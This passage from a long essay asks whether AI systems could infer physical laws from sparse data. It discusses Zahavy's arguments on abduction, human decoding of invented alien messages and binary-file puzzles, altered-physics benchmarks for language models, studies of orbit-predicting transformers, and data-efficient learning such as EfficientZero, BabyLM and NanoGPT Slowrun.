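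Hints are harder to detect than leaks. The physicists of 1900 had many unexplained results and didn't know which would overturn their theories. If there were a thousand such puzzles, telling a model which one to work on would give it about ten bits, more than twice the figure given above for Mercury's match. GPT-1900's prompts gave this kind of help, since they contained results that people chose with hindsight. Rewards can do the same if their designer knows which answers turned out to be right. The five researchers' protocol tries to limit hints, but someone still has to pick the discovery, and they would pick a puzzle they already know led somewhere.

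If a model passed with no leaks or hints, that would be remarkable and would settle much of the argument about whether language models can do creative science. It would also support the view that thought can get ahead of new data. But it would not show that sparse data are enough, because TypewriterLM's training text is perhaps 40 billion words, which would take a person about 900 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day.

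### Is a new axiom a kind of compression?

Zahavy doesn't think that current language models could repeat Einstein's discovery. He argues against the view, associated with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is compression, in which a scientist looks for the shortest description of the data. Zahavy answers that Einstein had almost nothing to compress. Newton's predictions were so good that a system trained to reduce its errors would have had hardly any left to reduce, and so no reason to rebuild space and time. It would have explained the remaining error by proposing an unseen planet, as Le Verrier did.

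Einstein also couldn't have deduced his starting principles, because deduction begins from principles. Zahavy concludes that discovery needs a third kind of reasoning, abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks Einstein did this by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that a system which knows only text can't do the same. He accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that language models can already choose the most plausible explanation from a list of known ones, but he thinks they can't invent an explanation for which no words exist yet.

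The argument about errors is persuasive against a system that only makes small improvements to its current theory, but weaker against compression as an ideal. Describing a hidden planet takes a mass and six numbers for its orbit, or about 70 bits at ten bits each, and explains only Mercury's orbit. General relativity takes bits to state its equations, but it then explains Mercury's orbit with no extra numbers and removes the need for a separate rule that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Zahavy anticipates part of this reply, saying that the theory looks simple only in hindsight and that the route to it led through longer and uglier equations. That difficulty applies to searching step by step, which Solomonoff induction doesn't do.

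*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) asks more generally whether some discoveries require a change in the space of possible explanations. An ideal reasoner would not need such a change, since its space already contains everything computable, but a real system may well need one. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. It lists AI examples of the first two and puts a question mark under the third. It also notes that major changes in physics often begin where data are sparse or misunderstood, whereas AI's greatest successes, such as predicting protein shapes, came where data were plentiful.

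Zahavy's claim about the body is the least supported part of his argument. Einstein said that words played little role in his thinking, but his report doesn't show that every mind must work that way. The lift and the falling man are also easy to describe in words, which is how everyone else learned about them. Zahavy himself expects that systems able to act inside realistic simulated worlds could supply what is missing, so his argument doesn't imply a limit on superintelligence. If anything, it supports Yudkowsky's position, because it depends on Einstein having found the right theory before the data required it.

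### Testing models on discoveries still to come

Strong modern models can't take the historical test fairly, but they can be tested on questions whose answers came after their training. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. They counted a discovery only when a model's proposal exactly matched an answer that postdated its knowledge cutoff. Models found more of these answers when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once.

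In their theory, true and false guesses come from the same pool of plausible statements nobody has seen. If a model's guesses have on average an even chance of being true, it will produce one false statement for each discovery, and if the chance is one in ten, it will produce nine. A grader in the Einstein test should therefore count how many wrong theories a model proposes as confidently as the right one, because a long enough list might include the right theory. The tasks are very different from Einstein's, since the models knew what form the answer would take.

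Models are now very good at the steps Zahavy calls deduction. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reported that an OpenAI model had solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that some of its disagreements with the experts exposed mistakes in the experts' solutions. The report also cites the physicist Suvrat Raju, who thinks models still lack the taste to choose a question worth asking.

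In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, written with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), his approach gives finite answers where calculations usually produce infinities, and it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". The model could draw on far more physics than Einstein could but, as with gravity in 1907, there was almost no new data. According to Science 2.0, physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity but no experiment to decide between them.

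## How well do people and AI models decode unfamiliar data and unfamiliar worlds?

Nobody can run *That Alien Message* as an experiment, but people have tested parts of it. Volunteers have decoded invented alien messages, and researchers have put AI models into simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics to see whether the models could find the laws. The people who run these tests know the right answer, unlike physicists working on quantum gravity.

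### A message on Twitter

In April 2016 René Heller, an astronomer at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook. He asked people to imagine that a telescope had received them from a star 50 light years away. Participants had until 3 June to answer six questions, such as how tall the aliens are and how old their planetary system is. He described the results in *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (2018).

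The digits form seven black-and-white pictures. The number of digits is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757, so only eight row widths leave no partial row, and a width of 359 gives seven pictures of 757 rows each. The second picture counts from 0 to 756 and the third lists the first 757 prime numbers, which shows how the senders write numbers. The fourth shows a wave with two very large numbers above it. The last three show an alien, the telescope that sent the message, and four planets or moons, each with two numbers.

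The page with the wave lets a solver convert the aliens' units into ours. Its first number is the signal's wavelength, 66.3 cm, in the aliens' unit of length, and its second is the 50 years the signal took to arrive, in their unit of time. The first number above the alien is about 3.7 times the first number above the wave, so the alien is 3.7 × 66.3 cm, or 2.45 m, tall. A solver could work out the height without knowing that Heller based the units on constants of nature.

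Heller received 305 replies, including wrong answers, requests for hints, insults and reports of contact with aliens. Sixty-six were correct, and the 71 people who worked on those included two high-school students. Heller thinks about half of the solutions were fully independent and the others benefited from online discussion, including a spoiler posted on Reddit on 7 May. Only a few submissions before that date were correct, but most later ones were.

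Dozens of people decoded the message, but we don't know how many tried, so 66 out of 305 is not a success rate. The Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016) in Puerto Rico, which publicised the challenge, mentions about 30 people whose answers were not fully correct, but people who made no progress had little reason to write in.

Heller's solvers also had far more in common with the sender than the humans in Yudkowsky's story have with theirs. Heller says a truly blind test is impossible on Earth. His solvers knew what a sine wave and a telescope look like, and his questions told them to look for a height and a lifetime. He accepts that people might not have interpreted the numbers correctly without the questions. Even with the questions, many mistook the second number on the wave page for the wave's period.

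People did worse in an earlier trial. In 1962 the astronomer Frank Drake sent a coded picture to nine colleagues who had attended a conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Only Bernard Oliver replied, with a string of digits that formed a picture of an olive in a Martini glass. Oliver had clearly worked out that the message was a picture, but Heller thinks even an educated person could hardly have interpreted its contents. About a year later, an electronics engineer decoded the message after seeing it in a magazine for amateur code breakers.

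### A file solved in two days

In June 2022 a member of LessWrong set a contest to test whether people with limited time and brainpower could do what the humans in the story do. The organiser posted a binary file, along with a tale about a friend at NASA, and gave readers about two weeks to find a short program that would generate the file. Readers worked together in the comments and solved it in two days.

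The file contains 2,095 numbers. The first three are 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and a simple rule produces the rest. The number at the current position is x, and the next one is y.

- If x or y is above 2 or below −2, write x/2 at the end of the list and move forward one place.
- Otherwise, write xy + 1, x − y and y − x at the end of the list and move forward two places.

The fourth number is therefore 0.65, half of 1.3, and the fifth is 1.05, half of 2.1. The sixth is −0.5 × 0.65 + 1, or 0.675. A tag system is a process that reads from the front of a list and writes to the end. Tag systems normally use symbols, but this one used continuous quantities.

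The organiser had expected the puzzle to be tricky because each number is far from the numbers that produced it. The list grows faster than the reading position moves, so each new number depends on a pair about 73 per cent of the way along the existing list.

One participant noticed that the file made sense when read as 64-bit numbers in double precision, a standard computer format for fractions. All the numbers were then between −4 and 4.2, and the first few were simple ones such as 1.3. Pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15 recurred. Another participant found that groups of bits tended to resemble groups a fixed fraction of the way back through the file. The eventual solver saw that some numbers were half of earlier ones, tried simple combinations, and found xy + 1 and x − y. The solver's program reproduced the file exactly.

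That program is about 330 characters long, or 2 per cent of the size of the file. An ordinary zip program could only shrink the file to 59 per cent of its original size. The volunteers found this short program without searching all the possibilities, as Solomonoff induction would.

The main complaint was that aliens would hardly use the same number format as our computers, and the solver said that knowing the format had saved a lot of time. The organiser regretted choosing it, but suspected that the backstory had made some people reject the correct idea too quickly. The file was also a complete, noiseless record of a small process, whereas scientists usually get a few noisy measurements of a much larger one. The organiser still counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence, which seems fair, but the contest mostly tested whether people could find a rule once they could read the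 numbers.

Someone then posted a harder file with a few hints. They thought the first file had been too easy because each number was a simple function of two earlier ones, so people could guess one relationship at a time and check it. They would have been shocked if anyone had solved the new file, and partly wanted to show that people are very bad at recovering even fairly simple programs. Nobody seems to have solved it, but this is weak evidence because, as one reader pointed out, many people had probably used up their effort and interest on the first file.

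### Reading a file with no known format

The contest grew out of an argument on the same forum about whether anyone could work out the contents of a binary file without being told what it was. A sceptic pointed out that real video files are nothing like the neat grid in the story. Most video formats store each frame partly as changes from the one before. Professional cameras often save raw data in undocumented formats, and some manufacturers encrypt parts of the file.

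The sceptic also distinguished a file's structure from its meaning. Someone might discover that a file consists of 20-byte records and that the first four bytes of each record change slowly, but that wouldn't reveal whether those bytes recorded a temperature or a pressure.

People on the other side replied that neighbouring points in a picture tend to resemble each other. Arranging the data at the wrong width breaks this resemblance, so a program can try every width and keep the one that gives the smoothest picture. The analysts in the story find the rows of their grid this way.

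A computer could try all the possible layouts, although the sceptic objected that there were too many. There are 1,953 ways to divide 64 bits among three colour channels and 39,711 ways to divide them among four. A picture of 1,280 × 720 points has 117 possible widths, so testing every width with every division would take about 4.9 million trials. If each trial compares 10,000 pairs of neighbours, a laptop could finish in a few minutes. If the solver also doesn't know the number of bits per point (up to 64) or the length of the file's header (up to 138 bytes), the work grows by a factor of about 2,000 and would take a day or two.

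The sceptic also argued that a smoothness score can't pick out the right picture because there are vastly more possible pictures than possible scores. That would hold for a search over all possible pictures, but this search compares only some billions of ways to read one file, and very few of the wrong ones would look smooth. Some would, such as a reading that swaps red and blue everywhere. The swap leaves neighbouring pixels just as similar, so the method can't determine which channel is which colour.

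The sceptic had a stronger case with compressed files. Compression removes much of the similarity between neighbouring values, which leaves the search little to use. One defender of the idea doubted that the method would work on JPEG photographs and accepted that nobody could decode a well-encrypted file. So a clever reader could probably decode raw pixels, but not just any file.

A boxed AI would probably get raw pixels. One participant pointed out that developers training a neural network on pictures give it the colour values directly as numbers, because this makes learning easier. This solves the format problem for the AI, so the sceptic's best arguments no longer apply.

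The sceptic also explained how engineers work out unknown file formats. They enter a known value in the software that produces the files and see which bytes change. Then they alter some bytes, load the file back in, and read the error messages. Each step is an experiment that rules out some explanations. The sceptic doubted that someone who could only collect more files would ever work out the format, unless the files happened to include a description of it.

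### A program that found conservation laws

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a program in *Science* that found physical laws in recordings of moving objects such as pendulums. Some readers thought this was the proof of concept Will Pearson had asked for. The program varied and recombined equations and kept the best ones. It searched for conserved quantities, expressions such as total energy whose value stays the same while the objects move. Many expressions are constant for trivial reasons (the sum of sin² and cos² of any angle is always 1), so the program preferred ones that also predicted how the measured quantities changed together.

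A writer on LessWrong argued that the program had already beaten people at one narrow task, since no human can watch a complicated mechanism for a few seconds and write down the law that governs it. The writer also warned that extrapolating from the program to a superintelligence was like guessing an Olympic sprinter's speed by watching a baby crawl.

A sceptic replied that it is easy to get impressive results by giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits it needs and then being surprised when it finds the last one. The Cornell team had reduced the video to a few variables, picked heavy objects and short recordings so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program to look for conserved quantities in a system that they knew had some. The figure of 89 is rhetorical, but it shows how much the help could matter, because a machine with 89 of the bits has to choose between two possibilities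 instead of 2^90. Later tests have removed more and more of this help.

### Familiar laws with a twist

Language models have read physics textbooks, so one that names Newton's law after seeing an apple fall may only be remembering it. To deal with this, researchers train models on old text, as with GPT-1900, or use altered-world tests. In these tests, a model must find the laws of a simulated world whose physics differs from ours, so the textbook answer is wrong.

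NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, alters well-known formulas. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives an example in which the force of gravity falls with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the benchmark as 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, in which the model chooses experiments and must recover the hidden equation. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) reports that each area has 27 tasks, one for each combination of three difficulty levels, three versions of the law and three settings. In the simplest setting the model studies the formula alone, and in the others the formula is part of a larger system of known equations.

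In the gravity example, a model could rule out Newton's law with two exact measurements, one at twice the distance of the other. Doubling the distance divides the force by 4 under Newton's law and by about 2.8 under the altered law. Noise makes this harder. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest models in Zheng's study solved roughly 30 per cent of the complex tasks, and that even a minimal amount of noise halved their performance.

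NewtonBench still gives models important help because, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, they already know which variables matter in each task. For example, they know that the force depends on mass and distance and not on the colour of the objects. Scientists seldom start with that knowledge.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* tests models on real scientific data and on altered laws. In the real cases, a model has to find a formula that respects the physical constraints of the problem and predicts held-back observations better than the published formula does. The models often produced a better formula than the one they finally chose, so current models have trouble recognising the best of their own candidates.

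### Twenty-two worlds with unusual physics

Wiemann and colleagues built 22 worlds in which particles move under strange forces, to test a model without telling it what sort of law to expect. In one world, the force between particles fades exponentially with distance. In another, the force reverses direction at regular intervals. Others have a constant drift in one direction or contain massive particles that the model can't see.

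In each round, the model chooses where to place particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and the simulator returns their positions and velocities with 5 per cent noise. The model can also have a computer fit any formula it proposes. After at most 16 rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. An attempt passes if the program's error is below 10 per cent, relative to how much the particles move, and a separate AI judge gives the explanation at least nine out of ten, using criteria that physicists wrote. Each of the 11 models, five of which are in the table, had five attempts at every world.

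| Model | Worlds passed per attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts | Average explanation score | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

The paper's main result is that the best model passed half of the worlds, counting a world as passed if any of five attempts succeeded. Someone exploring a new world would have no examiner to tell them which of their five theories was right, so the model's 26.4 per cent pass rate on a single attempt is closer to what it could do unaided.

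These scores are from May 2026, and both companies have released stronger models since. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7 per cent of worlds per attempt, up from 0.9 per cent for its predecessor, so the scores are weak evidence of what the next few models will do, and even weaker evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

### Choosing what to measure

The strongest models consistently failed in worlds where something important was hidden, such as unseen particles, several unidentified kinds of particle, or an extra dimension. To succeed in these worlds, a model has to propose something it hasn't observed, because fitting a better curve to the variables it has won't work. Le Verrier made this kind of proposal when he predicted the planet Vulcan, though Vulcan doesn't exist and the hidden features of these worlds do.

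Wiemann and colleagues blame most of the failures on too little experimentation. They compare two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at the world where the force keeps reversing, made with the same equipment and differing only in the measurements the model chose. In one, the model noticed in its first results that the velocities went back and forth. It asked for measurements over much longer times, worked out that the force changed with time, and had the right law after four rounds. In the other, the model guessed from early measurements that the force fell off in proportion to distance. It then measured at shorter and shorter times, too short to show the reversal, and confidently submitted the wrong law after five rounds.

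A few measurements at longer times were enough for the first attempt, but ten times as much data from those short times would not have helped the second much.

To see how much the choice of experiments mattered, Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which a computer placed the particles at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the experiments themselves. The open-source models did about equally well either way, which suggests they weren't choosing experiments with much skill. GPT-5.5 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 when both had 2, 4 or 8 rounds, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth round. Claude's kept improving up to the sixteenth and ended slightly better than GPT-5.5's.

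Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. It mostly failed because it never considered the right kind of law, which adjusting the numbers cannot fix. They cite a study of AI agents in eight scientific fields by Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of their runs and changed their minds because of a refutation in only 26 per cent.

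The effect of noise depended on how much information each experiment provided. In a world with two particles, both leading models' explanations became much worse once noise passed 20 per cent. In a world with 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50 per cent noise. It recognised that the measurements were unreliable and planned long runs and repeated trials.

### Good predictions from a wrong law

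In one world, a force falls off with distance more slowly than usual. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law and predicted the test particles' motion with an average error of 0.0005, far inside the limit. The judge gave its explanation five out of ten because it missed the slower falloff.

The wrong law could predict that well only if the test particles stayed where the two laws differ little, so the data may not have been enough to tell the laws apart. But Qwen3.5 chose the experiments itself and could have tried larger distances. The wrong law is good enough for predicting where the particles will go in similar conditions, but it would fail when applied to something new.

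Knowledge of our own physics clearly helped in some worlds. In one with two-dimensional gravity, where force is inversely proportional to distance, Claude Opus 4.7 found the correct law from 14 particle tracks. It recognised the force as the natural two-dimensional version of Newton's and supplied the matching constant, 1/(2π), about 0.159. The computer's fit to a few of the noisy tracks gave a less accurate value, 0.191. A system without knowledge of the mathematics of two-dimensional gravity would have needed many more tracks to get the constant right, and might not have recognised its significance.

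Existing knowledge may also have hindered the models. One world had a plain inverse-square attraction, and the two strongest models had more trouble with it than others did. The instructions warn every model that the laws may differ from ours, so the stronger ones may have been looking for an unfamiliar law, though the paper doesn't establish this.

### Exploring without a task

In all of these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, LongChang, that doesn't give this hint. It puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and tells it to explore freely and report what it learns. The model can push, throw and hold objects and design its own equipment, and it has up to 100 turns.

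One of the 15 scenes has ordinary physics, and each of the others changes one law. A report counts as a discovery only if it identifies the altered law, including when and to what it applies, and the recorded experiments support everything the report claims. An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, decides whether a report meets both conditions.

GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. The percentages are consistent with three runs in each of the 14 altered scenes, which would mean GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 7 of 42 runs.

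The zeros exaggerate the difference between the models. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, close to GPT-6 Astra's 19.0 per cent, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. Seven of the twelve models never passed this check, even when their observations were ordinary, so it appears to be very strict. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, so a second judge from another company would have made the comparison more convincing. Yang and colleagues tested no humans, so we can't say whether a physics student would do better.

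One of the clearest examples is a scene in which a constant force drives a red ball north, but any push or throw switches the force off for ten units of time. GPT-6 Astra was about to test collisions when the red ball started to move by itself. It put its plan aside, measured the delay, found that pushing a different ball also reset the delay, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart, which gave it the same crucial information, but carried on with its original plan.

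In another scene, red and blue balls changed colour when they collided. Either the balls were swapping colours or each one was flipping to the opposite colour, and both explanations fitted the first two collisions. GPT-6 Astra then collided two red balls. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red. More collisions between red and blue balls could not have settled the question, because both explanations predict the same result.

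The scene with ordinary physics tested whether models would claim altered laws that weren't there. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it (36.1 per cent) for doing so or for giving unsupported explanations. DeepSeek Flash, for example, decided that a grey floor tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving before each push, so the comparison was unfair.

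Yang and colleagues also changed the conditions for GPT-6 Astra:

| Condition | Discovery rate | Successes in 42 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns | 16.7% | 7 |
| Told to look for altered laws and given a clue | 28.6% | 12 |
| Free exploration, up to 500 turns | 14.3% | 6 |
| Free exploration, no building of equipment | 4.8% | 2 |

The extra turns made no difference because the model stopped after about 40 turns under either limit, sometimes with questions still open. The other differences amount to five runs each and could partly be luck. But their direction makes sense, because a clue shows the model which of many oddities matters, and equipment lets it measure things it couldn't by pushing balls around.

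Even with a clue, the model failed in more than two-thirds of its runs, so noticing something odd was only part of the difficulty. Many of its reports were accurate but incomplete. One showed that two red balls attracted each other, but not how the attraction changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. GPT-6 Astra made no discoveries in three harder scenes that Yang and colleagues designed using its past mistakes.

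Someone defending Yudkowsky's claim could reasonably say that these are weaknesses of present models, which give up early and overlook things a superintelligence would notice. Nothing in LongChang suggests a limit on what a better mind could do there. But the successes depended on intervening in the world, whereas someone watching the colour-changing balls through a webcam would have had to wait for two red ones to collide.

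### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

LongChang's models had too few informative observations. By contrast, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on 20 billion tokens of coordinates from 10 million simulated solar systems. The network learned to predict the planets' positions, and it then predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

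Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a force. Vafa and colleagues tested whether their network had learned Newton's law or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did. They trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that had already learned the law should need only a few examples. Its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and three of the five didn't include the distance from the Sun at all.

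Part of this test may have been unfair, because a network that sees only a planet's orbit can't infer how strong the force on the planet is. That force is proportional to the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light apples fall together. But a system that had learned Newton's law would still predict that the force grows as the planet approaches the Sun, so this doesn't explain why the distance was missing.

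Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Their networks nearly always proposed legal moves but often reconstructed the board incorrectly, and the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had apparently learned only enough about the board to predict the next move. A Solomonoff reasoner can also predict well without having the right explanation.

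These results count against the idea that a good enough predictor of raw data will automatically arrive at the laws behind it, but they don't show that it can't. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each axis into 7,000 strips and given each strip its own label, so the network started with no information that strip 3,500 was next to strip 3,501. Its internal map of space was still distorted after extensive training, which made it unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

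Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. It continued to fit the whole curve when given a long history of positions, but when given only the most recent ones it couldn't, and it developed an internal representation of Newton's force instead.

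This works because Newton's law determines a planet's next position from its current and previous positions, just as the first two grids in *That Alien Message* determine the third. In Liu's experiment, a network learned more physics when it was given less history, because with a longer history it could predict well without learning the law.

Liu and colleagues say their assumptions, that nearby points are similar and that the near future depends on the recent past, are simple and general and need little knowledge of the law itself. That is true, and a superintelligence might well try such assumptions without prompting. But the researchers knew they were looking for Newton's law when they chose how much history to hide, so some of the network's 90 bits came from the researchers.

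## How much data do learning machines need, and is the amount falling?

Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems, and it still didn't learn Newton's law, which Newton worked out from one. For most of the 2010s, comparisons like this made deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, look like evidence against Yudkowsky's story. In that story better minds need less data than we do, but the machines that beat people also needed the most data.

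### Thirty-nine days of Atari

Old Atari video games were the usual example of how much data learning machines need. In 2015 DeepMind published an agent called DQN, which learned to play dozens of these games from only the screen and the score. It used about 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of nonstop play at 60 frames a second. People learn to play acceptably within minutes, according to research cited in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020).

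DQN's learning rule accounts for some of the waste. For each joystick move, the agent estimated how many points would follow. After making a move, it adjusted that estimate towards the points it had just received plus its estimate for the next screen. If a mistake led to the loss of a life forty moves later, the penalty at first changed only the estimate for the last of those moves. It took many repetitions for the penalty to affect the estimate for the mistake itself.

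Researchers wasted some of the data because they were competing for high scores and could easily simulate more games, so they neglected efficiency. The 2020 paper found that an existing method could match its usual results in games such as Pong with 5 to 10 per cent of the data that people thought it needed.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, played 21 million games in training, which would take a professional player 11,500 years at five games a day. It had the exact rules and generated all of those games by playing against itself, so it needed no data from the outside world. Counting the games as data greatly overstates how much data it needed.

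### How EfficientZero learned in two hours

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, an agent that learns each game from 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. DQN used 500 times as much data. Researchers score these agents on a scale where random play gets 0 per cent and a human player gets 100. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) explains that the human also has about two hours to get used to the game.

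| Agent | Play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 39 days | 96% | 220% |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 109% | 194% |

The means are much higher than the medians because both agents scored many times more than the human in a few games. EfficientZero beat the human in 14 of the 26 games.

The agent saves data by learning a model of the game and planning inside it, an approach taken from MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program. One network turns the screen into a list of numbers called a state. Another takes a state and a possible move, and predicts the next state and the points the move will earn. Before each real move, the agent tries out sequences of moves in this model, mostly ones that look promising or that it has hardly explored. The move it examines most often is usually better than its initial guess, so it trains its guesses to match the results of the search.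 It also stores its games and learns from them again as it improves.

MuZero did badly with only two hours of data, so Ye and colleagues made three changes:

- MuZero's model learned from points, estimated values and chosen moves, which say little about a game that seldom awards points. EfficientZero also compares the state it predicted with the state it computes from the real next screen. This gives it at least a few hundred numbers of feedback per move.
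- The agent predicts the total points over the next few moves instead of the points at each one. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on exactly which frame.
- A stored game shows what a weaker version of the agent did next. EfficientZero keeps the points from the first few recorded moves and uses its current model to estimate the rest.

This is a small version of what the humans do in *That Alien Message*, where they think for ten years about each frame. EfficientZero started each game with no experience of other games, but researchers' years of work on these same games had shaped its design.

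A 2024 successor to EfficientZero raised the mean to about 240 per cent and the median to about 130. *Mixture-of-World Models* describes a single model that learned all 26 games and scored 110.4 per cent. The model needed about half the storage of the 26 separate models it was compared with, and roughly 3.5 hours of computation per game on ordinary graphics cards.

Human players still have the large advantage of a lifetime spent seeing keys, ladders and falling objects. In 2018 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, redrew a simple platform game so that its objects no longer looked familiar. The rules stayed the same, but the time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. Much of what looks like fast human learning in these games is knowledge that people already had.

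### What a child hears and what a model reads

Children hear a few million words a year. Frontier language models are pretrained on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). At five million words a year, a child would need 200,000 years to hear one trillion.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a contest to train language models on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Teams in its two standard tracks may use up to 10 million or up to 100 million words, which would take our child two years or twenty. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that teams may go through the text ten times and use as much computation as they like. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth contest, which adds a track for English,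 Dutch and Chinese together.

A model called AMLM won the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025. It learns by filling in hidden words, while an ordinary language model predicts the next word. Different words are hidden on each pass through the text, so AMLM learns more from ten passes than it would from ten identical repetitions. It also changes how it hides words as training goes on.

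The contest imitates childhood only loosely. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39 per cent of the first contest's text was the kind of language that children encounter. Simpler language might not have helped much, since a study cited in the paper found that training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar in English, French or German. The contest's main tests also concern grammar, such as which of two sentences is correct, whereas a ten-year-old can also follow a story, tell a lie and ask for directions.

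*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) gives a reason not to read much into these results. When a model has so little text, its design influences what it learns more than the data does. If a network learns grammar from 10 million words, that must be partly because its architecture and training procedure happen to suit language. The same may be true of a child's brain, which evolution had a long time to shape.

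### Buying data with computation

The NanoGPT Slowrun contest bears no resemblance to how children learn. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, using as much computation as they like, and try to predict unseen text as well as possible. In March 2026, Q Labs reported in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) that a group of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each did as well on this text as a standard model would with a billion tokens. Q Labs achieved this tenfold saving in data within a few weeks.

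There were 180 parameters for every token of text, which is easily enough to memorise all of it. The main difficulty in training on so little text is stopping the models from memorising it.

During training, each piece of text changes a model's parameters slightly. One pass through the text leaves much of its information unused, so further passes help for a while. Eventually the model starts to memorise particular sentences and gets worse at predicting new ones. Weight decay delays this by shrinking all the parameters a little at every step, which tends to erase patterns that aren't repeatedly useful. A pattern that helps with thousands of sentences is therefore more likely to survive than one that helps with a single sentence, somewhat like Ockham's preference for simple explanations. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that much stronger weight decay than usual lets larger models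 keep improving on a fixed amount of text.

Training several models and averaging their predictions helps even more, because the models make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives the correct next word a probability of 50 per cent and another gives it 2 per cent. Surprise is measured in bits and rises as the probability falls, so the first model's surprise is 1 bit and the second's is 5.6, an average of 3.3. The average of their probabilities is 26 per cent, which gives a surprise of 1.9 bits. The surprise of the combined prediction is never higher than the models' average surprise. A Solomonoff reasoner gains from the same effect when it averages over all programs. Developers can then train one smaller model to imitate the group, which keeps much of the benefit and takes less computation to run.

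Synthetic data is another way to use computation. A model writes new text, such as paraphrases or worked solutions to problems, and developers train the next model on it. This works best when a computer can check the text, for example by running a program or verifying a proof, so developers can discard mistakes. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since the rules of Go determine who won every game. Computation can derive consequences from what a model has already read, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody made. Rewriting old astronomy books would not have produced the 1919 eclipse measurement, though a good enough theory could have predicted it.

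Q Labs argues that learning from less data matters because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text, so data will eventually limit progress. Its tenfold saving is a large improvement for a few weeks' work, but frontier models are trained on at least 10,000 times as much text as the 100 million tokens in the contest, so the same saving would still leave them needing at least 1,000 times as much. The model it matched, trained on a billion tokens, is also very weak by current standards. Nobody has shown that the saving would be as large for a model trained on trillions of words.

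### Learning from one book

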